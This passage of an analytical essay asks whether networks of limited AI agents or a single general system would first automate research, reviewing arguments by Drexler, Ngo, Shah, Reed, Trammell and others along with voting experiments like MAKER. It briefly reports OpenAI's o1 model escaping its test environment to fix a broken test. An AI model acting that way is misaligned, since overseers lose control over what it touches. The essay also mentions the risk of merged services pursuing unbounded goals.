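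This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but the argument took place within one model. It therefore supports the idea that a single system can act as its own society at least as well as it supports the case for a network. The historical examples have the same weakness as Drexler's comparison to human organisations, because everyone in them, including the scribe, was generally intelligent. Evans and colleagues also expect people to remain part of these institutions, so the intelligence explosion they describe could happen without PASTA.

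### Firms and markets with general members

Unlike the patchwork hypothesis, *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) assumes that the individual systems are already AGIs, each about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues ask how such systems could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which by their standard must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. One of the four routes they consider is for many AGIs to work together.

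Such a collective could act like a firm. In the theory of group agency, an organisation can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members, for example when a company pursues a merger that most of its staff oppose. A fully automated company might be an agent in this sense. Its chief executive, also an AGI, might be able to talk to every employee.

A collective could also work like a market, in which prices combine what many agents know and want without anyone planning the result. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) treats a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together as one unit, because all three serve the same goal. Agents in a market, by contrast, pursue their own or their users' goals, even against the interests of the group. A firm whose agents share a goal can therefore commit to a ten-year research project, while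 a market does the research that somebody is willing to pay for.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the variety that comes from specialisation. They consider it an open question whether copies of one model with different instructions can provide that variety. They say that specialisation in current AI collectives is often superficial, and that the gains often come from parallel work. This is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, which needs members with skills that the others lack.

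Both DeepMind papers compare AI collectives to a research institute that solves problems too broad for any one scholar. The comparison fits *From AGI to ASI* better, since every scientist in the institute is generally intelligent. This matters because, as *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on the safety of such groups, explains, generally intelligent members can each take on several roles and interact flexibly, which Drexler's services can't. A patchwork would have to get that flexibility from how its members are connected.

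### A general group need not automate research

Under the patchwork hypothesis, the group has to be general even though no single member does. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It argues that an "archipelago" of isolated specialist systems would count as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself mostly specialised expertise. Even if that is the right use of the term, the specialists might still be unable to finish a project that needs several of them at once.

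PASTA requires the automation of research, whether or not the systems involved are generally intelligent. A network that handled law, accounting, teaching and customer service might pass the recognition test and still need a person to work out why an experiment had failed. Another network might automate chemistry, engineering and AI research but be useless for most other work. This second network would be PASTA even if one of its members could have done all the research alone, though it would then fail the test for patchwork AGI.

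## The case that a single general system would come first or win

A patchwork of agents depends on the connections between its members, which Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, considers the weakest part of Drexler's proposal. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For several reasons, he expects unified agents to win, even if services come first.

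Most of these arguments concern which design will be easier to build or will perform better. Even if they are all right, a collection of limited systems could still automate research, only later or at greater cost. His claims about indivisible tasks and combining the services challenge that possibility. If some research tasks can't be divided, or if only a general system can combine the services, a collection without a general member isn't enough.

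### Tasks that need an overall grasp

Ngo's example of an indivisible task is writing the post itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote essays.

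Research has the same problem. To suspect the freezer in the cancer-test project, someone has to connect laboratory practice, protein chemistry and a suspiciously good statistic. If three services each handle one of these and exchange summaries, the summaries may leave out the six years in a freezer because that detail didn't seem important at the time.

Drexler answers that knowledge comes in largely separate blocks. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately, and a chemical company would gain little by merging the daily work of its chemists and its accountants. Somebody has to manage across these fields, but he thinks the manager's knowledge overlaps only slightly with the specialists'. He adds that a single system would have to do the same subtasks, so putting them in one machine only hides how the work is organised.

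That argument is convincing for chemists and accountants, but Ngo's essay doesn't divide along such lines. Drexler allows services to have broad knowledge, so he could assign the whole essay to one service. That service would have the overall grasp. A research project that needed the same grasp for months would need a service that looked a lot like a general researcher.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized Drexler's report and discussed it with him by email. Drexler said that direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse because of the nature of the tasks, while Shah suspected that the limits of human minds are the reason. A reader of the summary proposed training one neural network to play a Mario game and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthens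 the connections. Strong connections would support Shah's view, though they wouldn't show that either network needed the other. Experiments that split a reasoning task between models bear more directly on the question.

### Whatever combines the services

Even if developers can build many effective but limited services, something still has to combine them to do new tasks, and Ngo thinks this requires a broad understanding of the world. A service that allocated other services on a large scale would probably also need superhuman planning, and it would have to follow a complex plan to completion. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build this service from bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about how well such a job can be divided.

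Drexler counts coordination as one more service. He also argues that an AGI would need some internal mechanism to combine its abilities, and he added in the emails to Shah that the same mechanism should work for separate services. The services could exchange lists of numbers like those in his scheme for matching tasks to services. Developers could also train services together when those services often work together.

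This shows that a general system has a coordination problem too, but not that a limited coordinator could solve it. If solving it takes broad understanding, a service that coordinates other systems will need broad understanding too. Drexler's view had moved in this direction by 2023. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his review of his earlier report, he expects the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions, coordinate other models and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He may have meant the coordinator together with the models it directs, and he expects such systems to be easier to monitor and correct than a unitary agent. Even so, it's hard to see this coordinator as a narrow system.

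A person could coordinate the AI systems instead. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person in a hurry could scan the options and choose by instinct. Ngo expects competition to remove that person. Once a chief executive can't improve on the advice she gets from one AI system, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. The services might then merge into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

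Their disagreement about the chief executive matters for safety, but it does little to settle how general the machines must be. When a person picks one of four research plans, most of the combining has already been done in writing them.

### Would connected services simply be an AGI?

In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't build an AGI by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving them access to other services over the internet. Drexler holds that AGI, unlike comprehensive services, requires conceptual breakthroughs. Dai found almost nothing in Drexler's report to show that connecting the services would be difficult.

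Shah agreed that the planner and executor together would be generally intelligent, but replied that Drexler wouldn't call them an AGI agent. Each would have a bounded job. The planner might think for an hour and produce a plan, and the executor would then carry out one step at a time. Nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal, which Shah took to be part of what Drexler means by an AGI agent. Dai still objected that a planner asked to cure cancer could produce a plan that killed everyone. Shah accepted that the point was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everybody.

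Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it. His comprehensive set of services is by definition as general as an AGI, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the connected system has dangerous goals and how soon it would appear after the services.

The planner matters most for automating research. Dai's machine is a collection because a developer could test the planner and the executor separately. But a planner that can work out how to do any task, and revise the plan when a step fails, may contain nearly all of the system's generality. If so, one member of the collection would itself be general.

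### Shared faculties and quick learning

People use mostly the same faculties for most tasks. A lawyer and an engineer both read closely, estimate and notice contradictions. Ngo argues that if many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to merge the services into one system than to build those faculties separately for each.

Drexler agrees that some abilities are useful almost everywhere, such as applying physical principles or knowing what behaviour is acceptable, but he points out that no service needs all of them. Developers could turn a shared ability into a separate service that many others use. For example, a driving system rarely encounters a child chasing a ball on the road, but it could consult a separate model of human behaviour that has learned from playgrounds, where this happens often.

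This works if the shared ability answers a clear question, such as where the child will run next. It works less well for something like common sense, which affects how a system understands the question. Every service would then need its own common sense, which brings back the duplication that makes small specialist models wasteful to train from scratch.

Ngo also thinks that a unified system would be more efficient if it could pick up new tasks as fast as people do, without retraining. Such a system would no longer be a service with a fixed job. Drexler answers that development services could build whatever is missing, though this would take some data and computation the first time. He also cites a much faster method, which recognises images with the same kind of nearest-neighbour lookup he proposes for choosing services. Given one labelled picture of an unfamiliar animal, the system stores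 the picture's position and gives the same label to later pictures that land nearby.

The new animal is still an item of a familiar kind, but a chemist who moves into immunology has to learn which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. Shah said he didn't understand well how people get good at a new domain so quickly, and he thought the classic worries about AGI were about this ability. Drexler's development services could perhaps provide it, but they would then be doing the kind of learning that makes people call a system general.

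### Would a unified system perform better?

Drexler's model requires each service to perform a specific, known task, so people must be able to understand what each part does and what it passes on. Ngo considered this a serious handicap because people aren't clever enough to know the best way to divide up thinking. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system according to its final results and let it develop its own internal divisions. Ngo noted that this approach was already beating others on the relatively simple tasks of 2019. He didn't object to an AGI with modules, as long as training could shape them freely.

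Shah had seen the same thing happen in computer vision and language processing, and he thought it was starting in robotics. He expected an integrated system to outperform a modular one on any particular task, given enough data, computation and model capacity. He conceded that the modular system would cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

Drexler questioned what it would mean to train a truly general system end to end, since conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He saw no compelling advantage in learning them all as one task. He would use end-to-end training within services, and he was willing to let services exchange representations that people can't read. Shah objected that closer integration would make the whole system opaque and remove the safety advantages of separate parts. Shah was probably right, but an opaque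 system can still automate research. Another commenter suggested that services might share a language model and send their errors back to improve it, which is one of many possible designs between separate services and a single system.

Two years after his summary, Shah gave a more detailed forecast. Structured systems do better when data, computation and model capacity are limited, and harder tasks require more of all three before an integrated system outperforms a structured one. As these resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people use structured systems for new, harder tasks. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond.

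This forecast is more favorable to collections than Shah's general position suggests. Research includes some of the hardest tasks, so a structured system might automate it before a unified one could. The collection would not have to keep its lead for Karnofsky's purposes, since PASTA would transform the world even if a better system replaced it a year later. But the collection's builders would presumably use the best integrated models available as its parts, and the forecast leaves open how general those would be.

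### From tools to agents

In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. An agent would carry out the best option itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, saying that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

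The commercial argument is that people slow things down. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most make the system twice as fast. People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

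Agents should also learn better because they can choose what to learn from. In a simple case that Gwern cites, a learner that picks its own examples needs roughly log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, instead of roughly 1/ε. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the highest of 1,000 temperature settings at which an enzyme still works. Random tests would take something like a thousand attempts, but a system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about ten. Gwern's other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned by predicting moves in human games and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

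These are good arguments against AI that only gives advice, but Drexler counts some agents as services. An agent could choose the temperatures for the enzyme and be useless at everything else, and AlphaGo was superhuman only at Go. Karnofsky's PASTA already has to act with very little human help. Gwern does argue that a program can achieve more by modeling and controlling more of its surroundings. That is some reason to give one system wider responsibilities, but it falls well short of showing that one system must have every ability.

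The commercial prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies build agents because users want them. It also argues that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them take more initiative. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

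### How the predictions have fared

Since 2019, general-purpose models have replaced many specialised systems of the kind Drexler envisioned. This supports Ngo's argument about shared faculties and Shah's about integrated training.

The 2023 post criticising Drexler for neglecting foundation models illustrates the economics with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. If developers can instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task, automating a hundred tasks costs about $1.1 trillion rather than $100 trillion. On these figures, companies can automate almost nothing until the general model exists and almost anything soon afterwards, so the general model has to come before the specialised systems.

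But the post also treats generality as a matter of degree. It estimates that training a model to automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computation as training one to automate a few valuable tasks. Models between those two levels could be very useful in a collection without being AGIs, so a collection could still automate science and technology before any single model reaches the higher level.

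The way these models learned also surprised Ngo's side. Ngo thought that the first AGI would probably learn as people do, by acting fairly freely in a world, and noted that many researchers planned to train agents in simulated worlds. Language models instead got most of their knowledge from text. Drexler took this as evidence that AI systems can acquire broad, human-like knowledge with little or no learning through action. It also weakens Gwern's claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents, although developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error training.

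Language models can also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples, which supports Ngo's view that one system would learn quickly across many fields. This usually doesn't change their parameters, so Drexler was right that developers could release a fixed version and still have a flexible product.

Drexler's account best fits how companies use the models. They give a model a bounded job, such as answering customers or reviewing code, and often have several agents work together on larger jobs. A general model can evidently be worth selling without becoming a single agent with open-ended goals. Shah's later forecast would also roughly predict the use of teams for harder work.

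Ngo may still be right that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone builds a superhuman AGI, but his explanation looks less likely. He imagined systems learning from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them, without understanding the law as lawyers do. Language models are trained on textbooks, novels and criticism of court rulings as well as court documents, so a legal service built on one starts with far broader abilities than Ngo imagined.

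His argument about the combiner is harder to test. Developers usually use a general-purpose model as the orchestrator, often a more capable one than they use for the subtasks. One would expect this if combining services takes broad understanding, but it doesn't show that a more limited orchestrator would fail. A company that already has a strong general model has little reason to try a more limited one.

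## The case that more AI agents in data centres would not be enough

Drexler and Ngo disagree about the form advanced AI will take, but both expect it to become capable of research. Other critics doubt that filling data centres with automated researchers would quickly change much outside the data centres. Some of their objections apply equally to a single AGI, so they are not reasons to expect a single AGI before a collection of AI systems that could automate research.

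### Learning without practice

Reed accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research, but he denies that superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow, because he thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise. A model that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam may still be far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI models. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each exercise, which corrects a single weakness noticed in a leading model. If skill carried over easily between tasks, AI companies would have less reason to pay for so many exercises.

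A model can practise a task only if it has records of people doing it or a chance to try it. Programming has left unusually good records, because the code people put online is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet holds only descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks are in that position today.

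Science is somewhere in between. A paper about the wastewater enzyme would describe the variant that worked and how the team tested it. It probably wouldn't mention most of the failures, or how somebody came to think of detergent. Training on papers therefore gives a model a lot of information about research but few examples of it being done.

The usual reply is that better models will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed thinks past gains came mostly from better data rather than better learning algorithms, and adds that efficient learning does not help where there is nothing to learn from. The second point is true, but few fields of science offer nothing to learn from. A biochemist who joins a new laboratory has no record of its failures either, but she reasons from what she knows about similar work and learns from her first few mistakes. A model that could do this would still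 need contact with a laboratory, though perhaps only for months.

Reed answers that automated researchers couldn't develop such a model in isolation. To find out which of two methods learns better on the job, they would need to test both on a varied set of real problems. Programming, mathematics and AI research would supply some of these inside a data centre, but nobody knows whether a method that learned quickly in those fields would also learn quickly in immunology. The week-by-week work at Mechanize is some evidence for Reed's view.

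### What simulation can and can't replace

Automated researchers could try to generate the missing practice themselves. Reed's first objection is that they would struggle to recognise good work in a field they didn't yet understand. Even in software, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. A model trained against these graders would partly learn to satisfy them rather than to write good software. Reed's title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

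Reed's second objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information doesn't exist until people act, because they reveal what they want by choosing. No simulator can look up whether customers will like a product that nobody has offered them. Reed spends weeks planning for the board game *Twilight Imperium*, but his plans are nearly worthless within five minutes of meeting the other players.

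This argument is strong for running a company or winning an election, but weaker for much of science. Whether an enzyme digests polyester doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so researchers can find out in a laboratory without selling anything. If robots do the laboratory work, AI agents can practise there.

AI agents have begun to do laboratory work. SciUniverse, a test that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 475*, has 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as producing a fluorescent protein and pressing ceramic pellets. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of them at about $41 per task, and the next best passed 32.5%. An agent that fails more than half the time can't run a laboratory alone, but records of its failures are the kind that Reed says are missing.

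Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy for itself, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects this to be slow and very expensive. A robotic laboratory is a much smaller project, but its experiments still take as long as the chemical reactions do.

### Who receives the feedback

Reed's argument counts against any AI confined to a data centre. An AGI would lack practice at running clinical trials, as would a group of limited agents. Collections may even have an advantage, because agents that work in hospitals, factories and law firms would learn which of their answers worked. The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe would grow out of such commercial use, and companies already use agents to write software and answer customers. Reed would probably agree, since he thinks superintelligence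 is possible and expects it to come through deployment. He disputes the idea that it could arrive within a year or so and take the rest of the world by surprise.

But a single general model could receive the same feedback. Its developer could place copies in all those workplaces and train the next version on what happened to them, as a car company does with its fleet.

Much therefore depends on who controls the records. Reed thinks organisations with data about real work have more power than they realise. A hospital that refused to share its records could train its own specialist model and sell that model's services. If enough organisations did this, the ability to do research would stay spread across many systems, whereas selling the records to AI companies would put the same experience into a few general models. Reed also suggests AI companies might take over whole industries one at a time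 to obtain the data, which would have a similar effect to buying it.

### What extra agents add

Naam's argument applies to collections that grow by adding agents. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems sooner, but finds that they do much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He compared the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The experimental gains were far lower at 100 agents, and the gap became enormous when he extrapolated both to a billion.

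Naam had already argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI research has steeply diminishing returns. OpenAI's AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback from better AI software to faster AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

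The token figures are weaker evidence than they seem. AI experiments use a lot of computing power, so researchers might run hardly any more of them even if the agents' suggestions were excellent. Counting experiments also doesn't measure whether researchers are choosing better ones.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has quantified the loss from adding agents. In results that Clark quotes, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so together they could finish in half the time. A company in no hurry would do better to let one agent work for longer.

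In Ord's general formula, multiplying the number of agents by *n* has the same effect as giving one agent *n*^λ times as many tokens. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it measures how much researchers get in one another's way. Ord finds that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for larger groups, a thousand agents would be worth as much as one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens.

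Karnofsky's feedback loop could still accelerate growth despite a loss of that size, though much more slowly, and only if ideas didn't become harder to find. If ideas in his duplicator example rose only with the square root of the population (λ = 0.5), growth would reach about 25% in the ninth year and 40% in the fourteenth, rather than 97%.

Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. He had told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't set one off.

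Naam thinks it is a harder question whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people credit to a large group of agents, suggests that they sometimes can. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that deep breakthroughs should come from groups of agents that think differently from one another, rather than from single systems. This is compatible with much of Naam's view, because he is mainly sceptical about vast numbers of copies of today's models, which lack that variety.

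The benefit of working together also depends on the goal. In *SwarmWorld*, Downes (2026) discusses an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which agents shared a simulated world and could develop technology. Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a range of technologies, and less when the aim was to find one record-breaking object. Some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers although nobody had assigned them those roles. Science needs a growing stock of methods and instruments as well as great discoveries, so this is mildly encouraging for collections of AI systems.

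The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, wasn't sure the argument mattered much, because the underlying models keep improving whether or not they work in groups. That is a good reason to think AI could automate research despite Naam's objection. But it doesn't support the idea that a collection could do so without any generally intelligent member. If progress comes mainly from better models, the members become more general as the collection becomes more capable.

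### Steps that have to wait

Naam's curves describe current agents, and better coordination might improve them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives a more basic reason for a limit. Two research teams that do identical work discover no more than one team would, whereas two identical factories make twice as many cars as one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

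Many tasks also can't start until others are finished. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models projects in which an agent can start a step only after others have finished the steps it depends on. Suppose a project has 400 steps that each take one unit of time, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 40. One agent needs 400 units of time and a million agents still need at least 40, so the million can be at most ten times as fast.

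Trying every possibility at once is not feasible. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

He proposes that economists treat the ability to use many researchers at once as a "parallelization technology". Effective research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. After automation, the number of researchers could grow extremely fast, with three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology keeps up, progress explodes, as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

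This is the best argument against relying on the number of agents, but it applies to general systems too. A million AGIs would also have to wait for a training run to finish. Trammell says that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Specialised agents may be slowed further because each handoff between them can add a step to the chain. In the cancer-test project, the critics couldn't begin until the planners had written something to criticise.

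AI systems doing research would also have advantages over human researchers. New copies can start with everything their predecessors knew, without years of training, and can share code and experimental logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. Developers might eventually make the copies more varied than a human team, and each copy might develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Faster chips would also shorten the chains.

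Trammell thinks hardly anybody has measured these limits, and he doesn't conclude that they will prevent or even delay an explosion. One test would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and see at what size the added agents start to duplicate work. Even Trammell's third outcome might be enough for Karnofsky's argument, which requires a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution but not growth that accelerates forever.

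### The pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces their research organisation, STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. This develops the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

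In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. An AGI would meet the same obstacle. To show that a blood test detects pancreatic cancer early, researchers have to follow apparently healthy volunteers until some of them fall ill, and greater intelligence wouldn't make the tumours develop sooner. Google DeepMind researchers whom Clark quotes likewise expect physical resources and real-world testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas.

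Kapoor and colleagues answer much of this argument themselves. They treat such bottlenecks as only the starting point of an analysis, and they ask whether simulated tests and reformed regulators could make trials faster. AI systems could help with both, and with recruiting volunteers and preparing applications. Delays are much shorter in some other fields. An AI company can start using a better training algorithm the week it is found, without a clinical trial. Progress will probably be uneven, with software far ahead of medicine, whether one system or many do the research.

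Their other claim, which bears more directly on collections of AI systems, is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, leading agents wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

Reviewers reject plenty of papers by people too, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. The gap could also grow while AI systems improve at both kinds of task, if they improve faster at the verifiable kind. But if the gap persists, it is a serious problem for a collection of limited systems, because dividing up research works best when each member has a job that somebody can test. Adding more agents that excel at well-defined jobs wouldn't have exposed the old samples in the cancer project. A developer could close the gap by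 training a model that handles open-ended work in any field of research, but that model might well be an AGI.

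## Whether research can be divided among limited systems

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake. A collection of limited systems working on a long project therefore needs a way to catch errors before they spread. Somebody also has to break the project into jobs that the members can do, which Ngo thought impossible for some tasks. Experiments since late 2025 show that a team of weak models can catch errors extremely well if the jobs are simple and somebody has already chosen them.

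### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out a solution for five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more disks. MAKER got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

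Each agent made a single move. It received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The program passed that position to the next agent. No agent received the rest of the game, so a long history couldn't cause errors.

For every move, the program asked several agents the same question separately and counted identical answers as votes. It accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. In the full run *k* was 3, so three identical answers at the start were enough to settle a move. A few moves took longer, and one took 18 rounds.

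The program also discarded suspect answers and asked again. It rejected anything in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer to such a simple question usually indicates confused reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely raised the average accuracy. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves, which matters because voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share.

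The chance of success is easy to work out if every wrong answer to a step is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Suppose an agent is right with probability *p*. Each vote moves the correct answer one point ahead with probability *p* or one point back with probability 1 − *p*, and voting stops when it is *k* points ahead or behind. By a standard result about gambling, the correct answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). All *s* steps have to come out right, so the whole task succeeds with probability

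(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

For an agent that is right 99% of the time, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. The chance of completing 1,048,575 steps is practically zero without voting (*k* = 1) and still negligible at *k* = 2, but it rises to about 34% at *k* = 3 and about 99% at *k* = 4. Going from three to four raises the cost by only about a third. Each increase of one in *k* makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long. GPT-4.1 mini got closer to 99.9% of the moves right, so a lead of three was enough.

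Voting works here only because the jobs are so small. An agent that is 99% accurate on each move would get 1,000 moves in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would take a very long time to collect two matching correct answers.

### What voting requires

The formula assumes that somebody has set out the steps in advance, that agents don't share errors, and that the right answer to each step is the one they are most likely to give. The puzzle meets all three conditions. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one. They acknowledge that ordinary code can also solve the puzzle.

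In some research, the steps are known in advance. A laboratory that screens 10,000 variants of an enzyme follows the same protocol each time, and a statistician may run one analysis on data from 500 hospitals. In most projects, though, the later steps depend on the earlier results. Nobody planning the wastewater project, for example, would have known to include a test of the effect of detergent.

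Meyerson and colleagues suggest having agents also vote on how to divide a task. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a task in two, and others vote on the proposals. Further agents solve the smallest pieces, and a vote decides how to combine them. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that can be split in well-known ways. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split finely enough, or can be split only in ways that would take too much computation to find.

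Errors were nearly independent in the puzzle. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. Errors are more correlated on harder questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three different models decide how prediction markets should be settled. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means independent and 1 means that two models always fail together. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the actual gain was smaller. Letting the models discuss their answers could make the results worse, because models adopted wrong answers that others had argued for persuasively.

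Models trained on the same papers probably also share a field's blind spots. Rewording the question could help a confused agent, but in the cancer-test project it wouldn't help one that lacked information about how proteins degrade in a freezer.

Adding more votes makes the result worse when agents are more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and all the others give the same wrong answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by four votes, the correct answer wins only about 16% of the time. Voting also fails when no agent finds the correct answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined the errors that majority voting made on a set of questions. In 83.1% of those errors, none of the three agents had produced the correct answer, so even a perfect judge couldn't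 have picked it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting scheme, recommends splitting such a step further or giving it to a more capable model. Using a more capable model may well work, but a collection that relies on one for every hard step is no longer made of limited systems.

Some of the hard steps in science appear to be like this. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an agent measures how a material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs four experiments and fits the results with a simulator, which may leave out real effects such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. When the simulator left out such effects, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight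 models didn't recover at all. A vote among the weaker models would probably have produced strong agreement on a wrong number.

The conditions are less strict when something outside the team can identify a correct answer. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a complete check, such as some programming problems, from open-ended tasks with no external check. If an agent finds the right answer 1% of the time and a reliable test can identify it, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including it. This favours limited systems in formal mathematics and much of software. A laboratory test can also check an enzyme, but 300 laboratory tests cost much more than 300 runs of a program.

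### Teams against single agents

MAKER was compared with single models writing out a whole solution, so its success doesn't show whether a team would beat one agent with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) compares teams with single agents given the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks.

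They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth had both an orchestrator and direct discussion between agents. The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

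| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
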